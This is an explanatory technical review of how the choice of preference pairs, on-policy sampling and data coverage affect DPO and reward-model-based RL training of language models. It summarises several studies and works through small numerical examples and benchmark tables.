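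The two datasets that made the model worse both paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from another large model, of 14 or 32 billion parameters. During training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good features that both answers shared.

The Allen Institute for AI used the delta approach for Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. As *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, more SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers therefore used the same kind of text in preference pairs:

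1. They collected 200,000 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, programming, science and chat.
2. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer to each prompt, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.
3. They filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those in which the model identified itself as another developer's. They left the rejected answers unfiltered, because a mistake there can make the contrast more useful.
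4. They trained for one pass with DPO, and tried different dataset sizes because too much preference training lowered performance.

This raised 11 of 17 benchmark scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3 shows that a model can learn from the contrast between two answers when imitating the better one no longer helps. It doesn't show that two weak answers are enough, because the chosen answers came from a strong model.

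The developers used one pair of models because few open models showed their reasoning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, they added preference pairs from a wider pool of models, labelled by a judge. The two kinds of data worked better together than either did alone.

A preference pair can be useful even when the chosen answer is no more correct than the rejected one. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on a smaller model's answers to 3,500 mathematics problems. They tested all four combinations, with the chosen and rejected answers each either right or wrong. The average score rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved it slightly. The answers may have differed in other useful ways, or some of the gain may have come from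 DPO training regardless of which answer was preferred.

### When two models are too easy to tell apart

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a single pair of models. They started with a preference dataset for OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, in which a language-model judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but used Qwen3-4B for every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B for every rejected one. Across six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on the original data raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 2.2 points, while training on the new data lowered it by 0.4.

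They also tried four other pairs of models. For the four models they trained on all five pairs, the average gain from the other pairs was between 0.1 and 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 for the original data.

They explain this by features that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looks only at this feature can guess the chosen answer with an accuracy of

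$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

When every chosen answer comes from a larger model and every rejected one from a smaller model, a model's habits can give away the label. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, guessing the label from bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. More data does not help, because the new pairs have the same pattern. When many models write the answers and a judge ranks them, the same model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits are a weaker clue to the label.

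Such clues were common in their data. The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3-4B pairs, compared with 55% of the original pairs. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but on GSM8K problems, a classifier given only the formatting still ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time.

During training, policies also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve as much. This fits the explanation that the policies learned formatting instead of quality, but does not prove it, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and train again.

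Using nine models to write the answers, still without a judge, raised the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for one model, from 0.8 to 2.0 for another, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for a third. A fourth did not improve. All four gains were well below those from the original data, so the judge, or the quality of the original answers, probably matters as well.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and matched the results from the original OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and did not test that pair of Qwen models. The pair's chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than its rejected ones, so a policy could not simply learn to write more. The learning rate may also have contributed to the conflict. Rates that suited the original data often damaged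 models trained on answers from a single pair of models, and Curci and colleagues tried lower rates in only some of their experiments.

### Can both views be right?

Pan and colleagues' findings are largely compatible with those of Geng and colleagues. The formula from Pan and colleagues allows a policy to become better than the chosen answers, and Geng and colleagues found that very weak chosen answers gave smaller gains. They disagree about chosen answers that are already better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving these further, but in Pan and colleagues' experiments the win rate kept rising as the chosen answers improved, up to the best ones.

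The choice of benchmarks may be part of the reason. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, while the large effect that Pan and colleagues found was mostly on AlpacaEval 2. But even on AlpacaEval 2, pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B brought Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 36.1%, just below the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues reached with their best chosen answers. The comparison is rough because the prompts and test settings were different.

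A direct test would first score the model's own answers, since Pan and colleagues do not report those scores. Researchers could then build pairs whose chosen answers score below, at and above that level, with the same range of score gaps between chosen and rejected answers at each level. Each source model should supply equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers, so that style does not reveal the label. SFT on the chosen answers alone would show how much the model gains from imitation.

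If the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters most, DPO should improve the model even when the chosen answers are worse than the model's own, and better chosen answers should add little if the gap stays the same. If the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the model can become, training on those weak pairs should not improve it, and results should keep improving as the chosen answers get better.

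### Some prompts are too hard

The value of a pair also depends on its prompt. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and treated prompts with a low average reward as difficult. They then trained two models with DPO on the best and worst of five answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

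| Training prompts | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Same number of easier prompts | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| All prompts | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 27.9% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 31.4% |

The hardest prompts still helped when used alone, but adding them to easier ones slightly lowered the win rate. Training on the easiest 30% worked better than training on all the prompts. However, 30% was also the best of the shares tested between 10% and 50% for Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the same benchmark, which may make the gain look larger than it is. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the easiest 30% beat the full set by only 1.3 points for Tülu-3-8B-SFT and 1.9 for Mistral.

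Better chosen answers to hard prompts did not raise Tülu-3-8B-SFT's win rate. When Xiao and colleagues picked the chosen answers from 20 samples instead of five, the win rate was 33.2% or 33.6% in two versions of the test, slightly below its earlier 34.4%. With chosen answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it was 34.4% in one version and 26.1% in another. So the quality of the chosen answer is not the most important factor on every prompt. A model may learn little from an answer that is too different from anything it can write.

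Average reward is an imperfect measure of a question's difficulty. Reward models are trained only to compare answers to the same prompt, so a low average may partly reflect the type of question. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the measure in more than 85% of a sample, which gives some support for using it.

The effect of prompt difficulty also depends on the model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, on the hardest quarter of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, almost the same as the 34.8% from easier prompts. Hard prompts that do little to improve a weak model may therefore be worth keeping for a stronger one.

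## Should the answers come from the model being trained?

The answers should usually come from the model being trained once it writes answers at least as good as those in the available dataset. During training, the model can drift towards answers that a fixed dataset doesn't contain, and sampling from the model lets a judge catch this. A weaker model may learn more from other models' answers first. In one experiment, training Llama-3 on its own fresh answers improved it three times as much as training on a fixed dataset. For Zephyr, a weaker model, fresh answers produced 0.4 times the improvement that the fixed dataset did.

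### An answer that nobody judged

Coverage is the extent to which the training data includes the answers a good policy would give. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only label is that A is better than B. The table compares two policies with the reference model, using $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
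| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sensible policy | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.490 | 0.62 |
| Policy that bets on C | 0.01 | 0.000001 | about 0.99 | 0.335 | 3.82 |

The reference model gives A and B the same probability, so the loss depends only on how many times more likely A is than B under the policy. That ratio is 97 for the sensible policy and 10,000 for the policy that nearly always answers C. The second policy therefore has the lower DPO loss, even though nobody judged C.

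The loss depends on how likely A is relative to B, not on the probability of C. It is the same for every policy that makes A 10,000 times as likely as B, whether C has a probability of 2% or 99%. A policy with A at 0.98, B at 0.000001 and C at 0.02 has an even lower loss, about 0.22. C's probability after training depends on the optimiser and on how the model generalises from A and B.

The KL-regularised objective does distinguish these policies, because it averages over all the policy's outputs. If A has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the sensible policy scores 0.91 and the policy that favours C scores −0.37.

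Fresh samples can expose the mistake while it is still small. If the policy gives C a probability $p$ and writes two answers, the chance that exactly one of them is C is $2p(1-p)$. This chance is 4% at the start, 18% when $p$ reaches 10%, and 50% when $p$ reaches one half, so a judge who prefers A to C gets more chances to correct the policy as it drifts. But if $p$ reaches 99%, only 2% of pairs compare C with another answer, and DPO learns nothing from two identical answers. Sampling therefore works best if it starts before then.

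The judge must also assess C correctly. A reward model's score for C is only a guess if the model was trained solely on the comparison of A with B.

### What DPO and reinforcement learning need the data to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They compare DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained on the same data. Global coverage requires a finite number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

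$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

A policy can put all its probability on one answer, so global coverage requires the reference model to give every answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. In the example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 50 because the reference model gives answer C a probability of 0.02. Local coverage limits the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's to $C_{\text{KL}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

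Let $J$ be a policy's score on the KL-regularised objective and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. Up to constant factors, the shortfalls are at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) \lesssim C_{\text{KL}} \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

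DPO needs coverage of all answers, while reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the answers that policies near the reference model would give. The second requirement is never stricter than the first, because $C_{\text{KL}}$ cannot exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their proof uses three answers, one of which has zero probability under the reference model. A DPO policy can fit the rewards of the other two with only a small error, making both slightly too low. The probabilities of those two answers then add up to less than one, so the third answer gets the remainder and the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite. The proof shows that such a policy meets DPO's accuracy condition, but not that training would produce it.

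The result for reinforcement learning assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the policy's KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$. Without this limit on the scores, reinforcement learning would also fail on the same three-answer example. The assumption is reasonable because developers often clip or rescale reward scores.

These limits are too loose to predict how large the difference will be in a real model. Llama 3 can write about $10^{51}$ different answers of only ten tokens, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large. Local coverage can be poor as well. A policy that gives 1% probability to an answer with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ has a probability ratio of $10^{18}$, although its KL divergence from the reference may be only about 0.4.

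DPO often works despite such poor coverage because a model's parameters affect many answers at once. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with shared features, DPO can make the best answer more likely even if that answer appears in no pair and every answer in the data becomes less likely. In the three-answer example, the best answer could be C.

### Limiting drift without new labels

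The theorem suggests an improvement to DPO that needs no extra labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the fixed preference pairs but also samples answers from the current policy to estimate the policy's KL divergence, and adds this estimate to the DPO loss as a penalty. In the three-answer example, any penalty weight above about 0.05 would make the sensible policy better than the one that favours C.

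A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. Using the model's new answers to limit its drift therefore seems to help, even when those answers aren't judged. But HyPO did worse than PPO at summarising, so limiting drift is probably only part of the benefit of on-policy training.

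More cautious training is also possible with a fixed dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several copies of the policy on separate parts of the data, using a slightly modified DPO loss. The combined policy gives an answer a high probability only if all the copies support it. Their guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy rather than every policy. It holds for a simplified setting in which each answer has its own probability, but the method also beat DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

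### How one round of training improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that when DPO trains on a new batch of the policy's own answers in each round, every round can improve coverage for the next. If the batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the best one. The new policy then writes more of the answers the best policy would give, so the next batch is more informative.

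Their coverage coefficient $C$ compares how much answers vary under the best policy with how much they vary under the policy being sampled. It takes the worst case over all the directions in which answers can differ and over all policies within a distance $R$ of the best one. To bring the policy within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one, DPO on the starting model's answers needs in the worst case at least about

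$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of about

$$\max\left(C, \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

If $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the fixed dataset would need 100,000 pairs, while on-policy DPO would need 6,400, in four rounds of 1,600. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of pairs needed in a fixed dataset, whereas with on-policy DPO it adds pairs mainly in the early rounds.

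The result depends on several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the judge labels pairs according to the true preferences.
- The policy belongs to a simple family, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how each answer's probability differs from the reference model's. The best policy belongs to the same family.
- The best policy's answers vary in every direction of the feature space.
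- Each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with $C$.

A language model meets the second condition only roughly, and when the judge is a language model, the policy converges to that judge's preferences, including its errors. The batch-size condition also means that if the starting model almost never writes a good answer, both methods need a great many samples before they learn anything, and on-policy sampling doesn't remove this difficulty.

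Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three on-policy rounds. Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on two of the other benchmarks, with 65.6% against 64.5% on ARC, a set of science questions, and 57.2% against 55.5% on TruthfulQA.

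They also compared five on-policy rounds with five passes over the first round's pairs, using a Pythia model that summarises posts. The on-policy model kept improving, while the other model stopped improving after about one pass and then got worse. Both runs started with the same model's answers, so the experiment isolates the effect of refreshing them, but refreshing them also gave the on-policy run five times as many labelled pairs. The result supports refreshing the answers when labels are cheap, but doesn't test the claim that on-policy training needs fewer labels.

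### When the best answers are rare

Two studies from 2024 had already compared fresh and fixed answers under controlled conditions. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of fresh answers depends on how often the reference model already writes the best answers.

Tajwar and colleagues first used artificial preferences about length, where the true reward is easy to measure. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. They varied how many answers they sampled at a time, so in some runs more of the updates used answers from a slightly older policy.

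| Preferred answers | How the preferences relate to the reference model | Effect of fresher answers |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest possible | It rarely writes very short answers | Faster learning and shorter answers |
| Closest to the average length | It often writes such answers | Almost none |
| The shortest possible, with 95% of the training answers cut short | It rarely writes very short answers, and most training answers are unlike its own | Larger than in the first case |

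They then used a more realistic set of preferences, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model in place of people. Fresher answers again led to higher rewards with each of two training algorithms.

Tajwar and colleagues also studied negative gradients, the parts of an update that push an answer's probability down. DPO, IPO and PPO have them, but SFT on the chosen answers does not. Methods with negative gradients generally did better than those that only imitate good answers, and fresh sampling helped further. Their explanation is that imitation pushes up the probability of all the good answers in the data, while negative gradients let the policy quickly concentrate on some of them.

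Lowering the probability of B also makes it possible for the policy to put most of its probability on C. SFT on answer A would give the sensible policy a loss of 0.03 and the policy that favours C a loss of 4.6, because the SFT loss depends only on the probability of A. A method that lowers the probability of B needs some check on where that probability goes.

### Is wider coverage the whole explanation?

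In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO. They used four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled all the preference pairs and later judged the results. The offline policy learned directly from these pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs, then judged the policy's fresh answers. Online training therefore used no extra labels from the larger model.

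The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting point, because a policy that moves further has more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. In both kinds of training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

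They tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| The fixed answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | The win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Measure how often each policy ranks a fixed pair correctly | Offline policies ranked pairs better but wrote worse answers |
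| Losses that compare two answers cause the problem | Imitate the better answer of each pair instead | A gap remained, except on general chat |
| The models are too small | Increase the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The most informative test shuffled the data saved from an online run. Training on that data in its original order would reproduce the run exactly, and shuffling changes only when the policy sees each prompt, answer and label. A little shuffling did no harm, but a full shuffle removed most of the benefit. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap.

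This is consistent with the three-answer example. The saved pairs cover what the online policy wrote, but a policy that learns from them in a different order can come to favour answers they don't cover. If the online policy never produced a particular bad answer, the saved pairs contain no example marking it as bad. On-policy sampling provides feedback on each policy's own mistakes, which even a large collection of another policy's answers may not include.

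The imitation test fits this explanation. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the better answer of each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Imitation has no negative gradient, so it does not push probability toward answers outside the data.

In the offline experiments, pairs worked best when at least one answer came from the SFT model that training started from. Pairs of answers from two later policies worked worse, even when those policies differed a lot in quality. So a fixed dataset is more useful if its answers resemble what the policy writes at the start of training.

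Most of these experiments used models with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Kim and colleagues later showed that an 8-billion-parameter model can also gain from fresh answers.

### When a fixed dataset works better

In most of these comparisons, the fixed answers came from the starting model or were similar to what it wrote. Many developers instead use answers from stronger models, which may include good answers that their own model almost never writes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, using UltraFeedback's answers from many different models.

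Three models each went through two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the fixed UltraFeedback pairs or two fresh answers per prompt from the current policy. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. Zephyr here is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT but before any preference training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
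|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained about three times as much from fresh answers (9.5 points) as from fixed pairs (3.1 points). Zephyr gained less than half as much from fresh answers (5.6 points) as from fixed pairs (12.7 points). After one round on the fixed pairs, however, Zephyr gained four times as much from fresh answers as from a second round on the fixed pairs.

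Sampling only two answers per prompt may have disadvantaged the fresh data, but this probably doesn't explain Zephyr's result. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues described earlier, a similar Mistral model trained on the best and worst of five fresh answers reached only 16.0%.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes good answers, so it benefits from varied answers that show what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good answers and benefits more from high-quality pairs, which it can often generate itself.

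Sun and colleagues tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, but better than UltraFeedback's chosen answers and, by Sun and colleagues' measure, less varied. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. An answer's source is therefore not all that matters, but the advantage of Zephyr's own answers in the second round suggests that being on-policy has a benefit of its own.

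A developer can check which stage a model is in before training:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts from the fixed dataset, with two answers to each.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge compare each of the model's answers with each of the fixed ones, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, train on fresh answers. Otherwise, train on the fixed dataset.

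One caption in the paper defines the score the other way round, but only this version matches the published algorithm and results. Sampling and judging take about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

Before training, Llama-3 won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round on the fixed pairs, which fits its switch to learning more from fresh answers. Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. They tested all five models before training and after each kind of first round, and the check picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3 and Zephyr, because the two options never differed by more than 2.4 points for the other three models, and some of those differences could be chance.

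The check failed only for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh answers. PairRM preferred Zephyr's answers to those in the fixed pairs 58% of the time, which favoured more fresh data, but training on the fixed pairs gained 8.5 points and training on fresh data only 5.5. When GPT-4 compared the two sets of answers, Zephyr's won only 46% of the time. Zephyr had just trained on PairRM's preferences, so its PairRM scores may have risen more than the quality of its answers. A developer who uses this check should therefore confirm that the model's answers are better with a second judge that wasn't used in training.

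## Does training a separate reward model get more out of the same preference pairs?

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning usually gives a slightly better policy than DPO on the same pairs. In the broadest comparison, the average advantage was 0.7 points, far less than the gain from choosing better preference data. The reward model probably helps mainly because it can score new answers, and the advantage can disappear when those scores are poor.

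It is puzzling that this two-stage route helps at all. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the labelled pairs, and sampling from the policy produces new text but no new human judgements. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. DPO uses the pairs directly, so we might expect it to do at least as well.

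One gap in this argument is that a reward model also has knowledge from pretraining. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that a reward model can be much larger than the policy, because nobody needs it once training ends. In DPO, the policy is its own reward model, so the two are the same size. But the two-stage route has also done better than DPO when the reward model and the policy had the same size and starting point.

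### The comparisons from 2024

In early 2024, leading chat products used PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, training 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on human preferences. On HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the PPO model's answer won 42% of the time in GPT-4 evaluations and the DPO model's won 30%, with 28% ties. Training with DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO in scores from a separate model.

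The gap was larger on SafeRLHF, where the more helpful answer was labelled as preferred if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. The table shows runs that started from the same SFT model, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, an existing model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs where both answers were unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
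| DPO, without pairs where both answers were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO on fresh answers, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues use the DPO model trained without the pairs where both answers were safe. Those were the only pairs labelled for helpfulness, so leaving them out makes DPO look weaker on helpfulness than it is. PPO still did better on both helpfulness and safety than any version of DPO trained on the fixed pairs.

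Their most striking result was on programming contests, where a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after DPO. But PPO's reward came from running tests on the code, so the result is not evidence about learned reward models.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods more broadly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model after SFT, and used up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, which used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

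| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest gains were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the datasets, from 54.7 to 61.0, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four.

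A better reward model helped PPO training less than expected. When Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers and kept the one with the highest score, a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved results by 10.3 points and a 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. After PPO training, the larger reward model's advantage was only 0.6 points, and most of that came from school mathematics.

These studies do not isolate the effect of the reward model, because PPO also trained on fresh answers and used a different algorithm. A cleaner test would compare DPO with the method from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, which trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy to match the reward model's score differences on those same pairs. This would show what the reward model adds without fresh answers.

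### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is any policy the language model can express. Training it then means minimising the DPO loss, so the best fit is the implicit reward of the DPO policy. Reinforcement learning on this reward leads to

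$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

This is true however many pairs there are and whichever answers they contain, provided that both stages find the exact optimum.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings in both offline and online runs. In the offline runs, the policy learned directly from human-labelled pairs. In the online runs, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 fresh answers to each prompt, and the policy learned from the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the number of human labels.

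Using the same loss removes one difference between the routes, but the online policy still trained on fresh answers. Another experiment comes closer to isolating the reward model. It replaced the human data with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, so both routes began with answers from the same policy. One round of training on the reward model's labels worked about as well as DPO on the original labels. However, a further round, in which the reward model labelled answers from the DPO-trained policy, did improve that policy.

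This suggests that the reward model's labels were no better than the original labels. Their advantage was that they could cover answers the policy wrote after it had changed. This fits the earlier evidence that training a policy on its own answers corrects its mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh answers are the full explanation, because the reward model's labels contain no new human judgements. But the theorem assumes perfect optimisation, and in real training fresh answers may help the policy use information already in the pairs. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online runs, the win rate barely changed, so adding more samples does not seem to help by itself.

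### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues think the main reason is that a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall is easier than working out which way to turn at every point.

A language model has a similar problem, because it chooses one token at a time. Under the best policy, the probability of the next token $y_t$ is

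$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might continue after $y_t$. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, each with a probability of 50%. The reference model goes on to give a correct answer 50% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy begins with A about 72% of the time. A reward model only has to recognise a correct answer once it is complete, but the policy also has to learn how promising each beginning is.

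According to Swamy and colleagues, training a reward model first finds a simple reward that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. If they are right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, there is little to plan. A round of online training after DPO raised the win rate by only about one point.
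- **Overlap with a human summary.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. To judge by this measure, a model would need to know the human summary, and could then simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

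Both tests came out as predicted, but the results could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the human summary, so it may simply have scored summaries poorly. The results support the explanation that predicted them, but fresh answers could still matter a lot.

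### Implicit rewards depend more on wording

DPO's implicit reward also tends to rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this gap is not explained by DPO having to learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

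The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the model with the implicit reward could not write any correct routes.

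This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that started with a probability of one in a trillion can gain one unit of reward and still have a probability of only about one in 45 million.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why DPO produces worse policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may matter for the quality of the policy.

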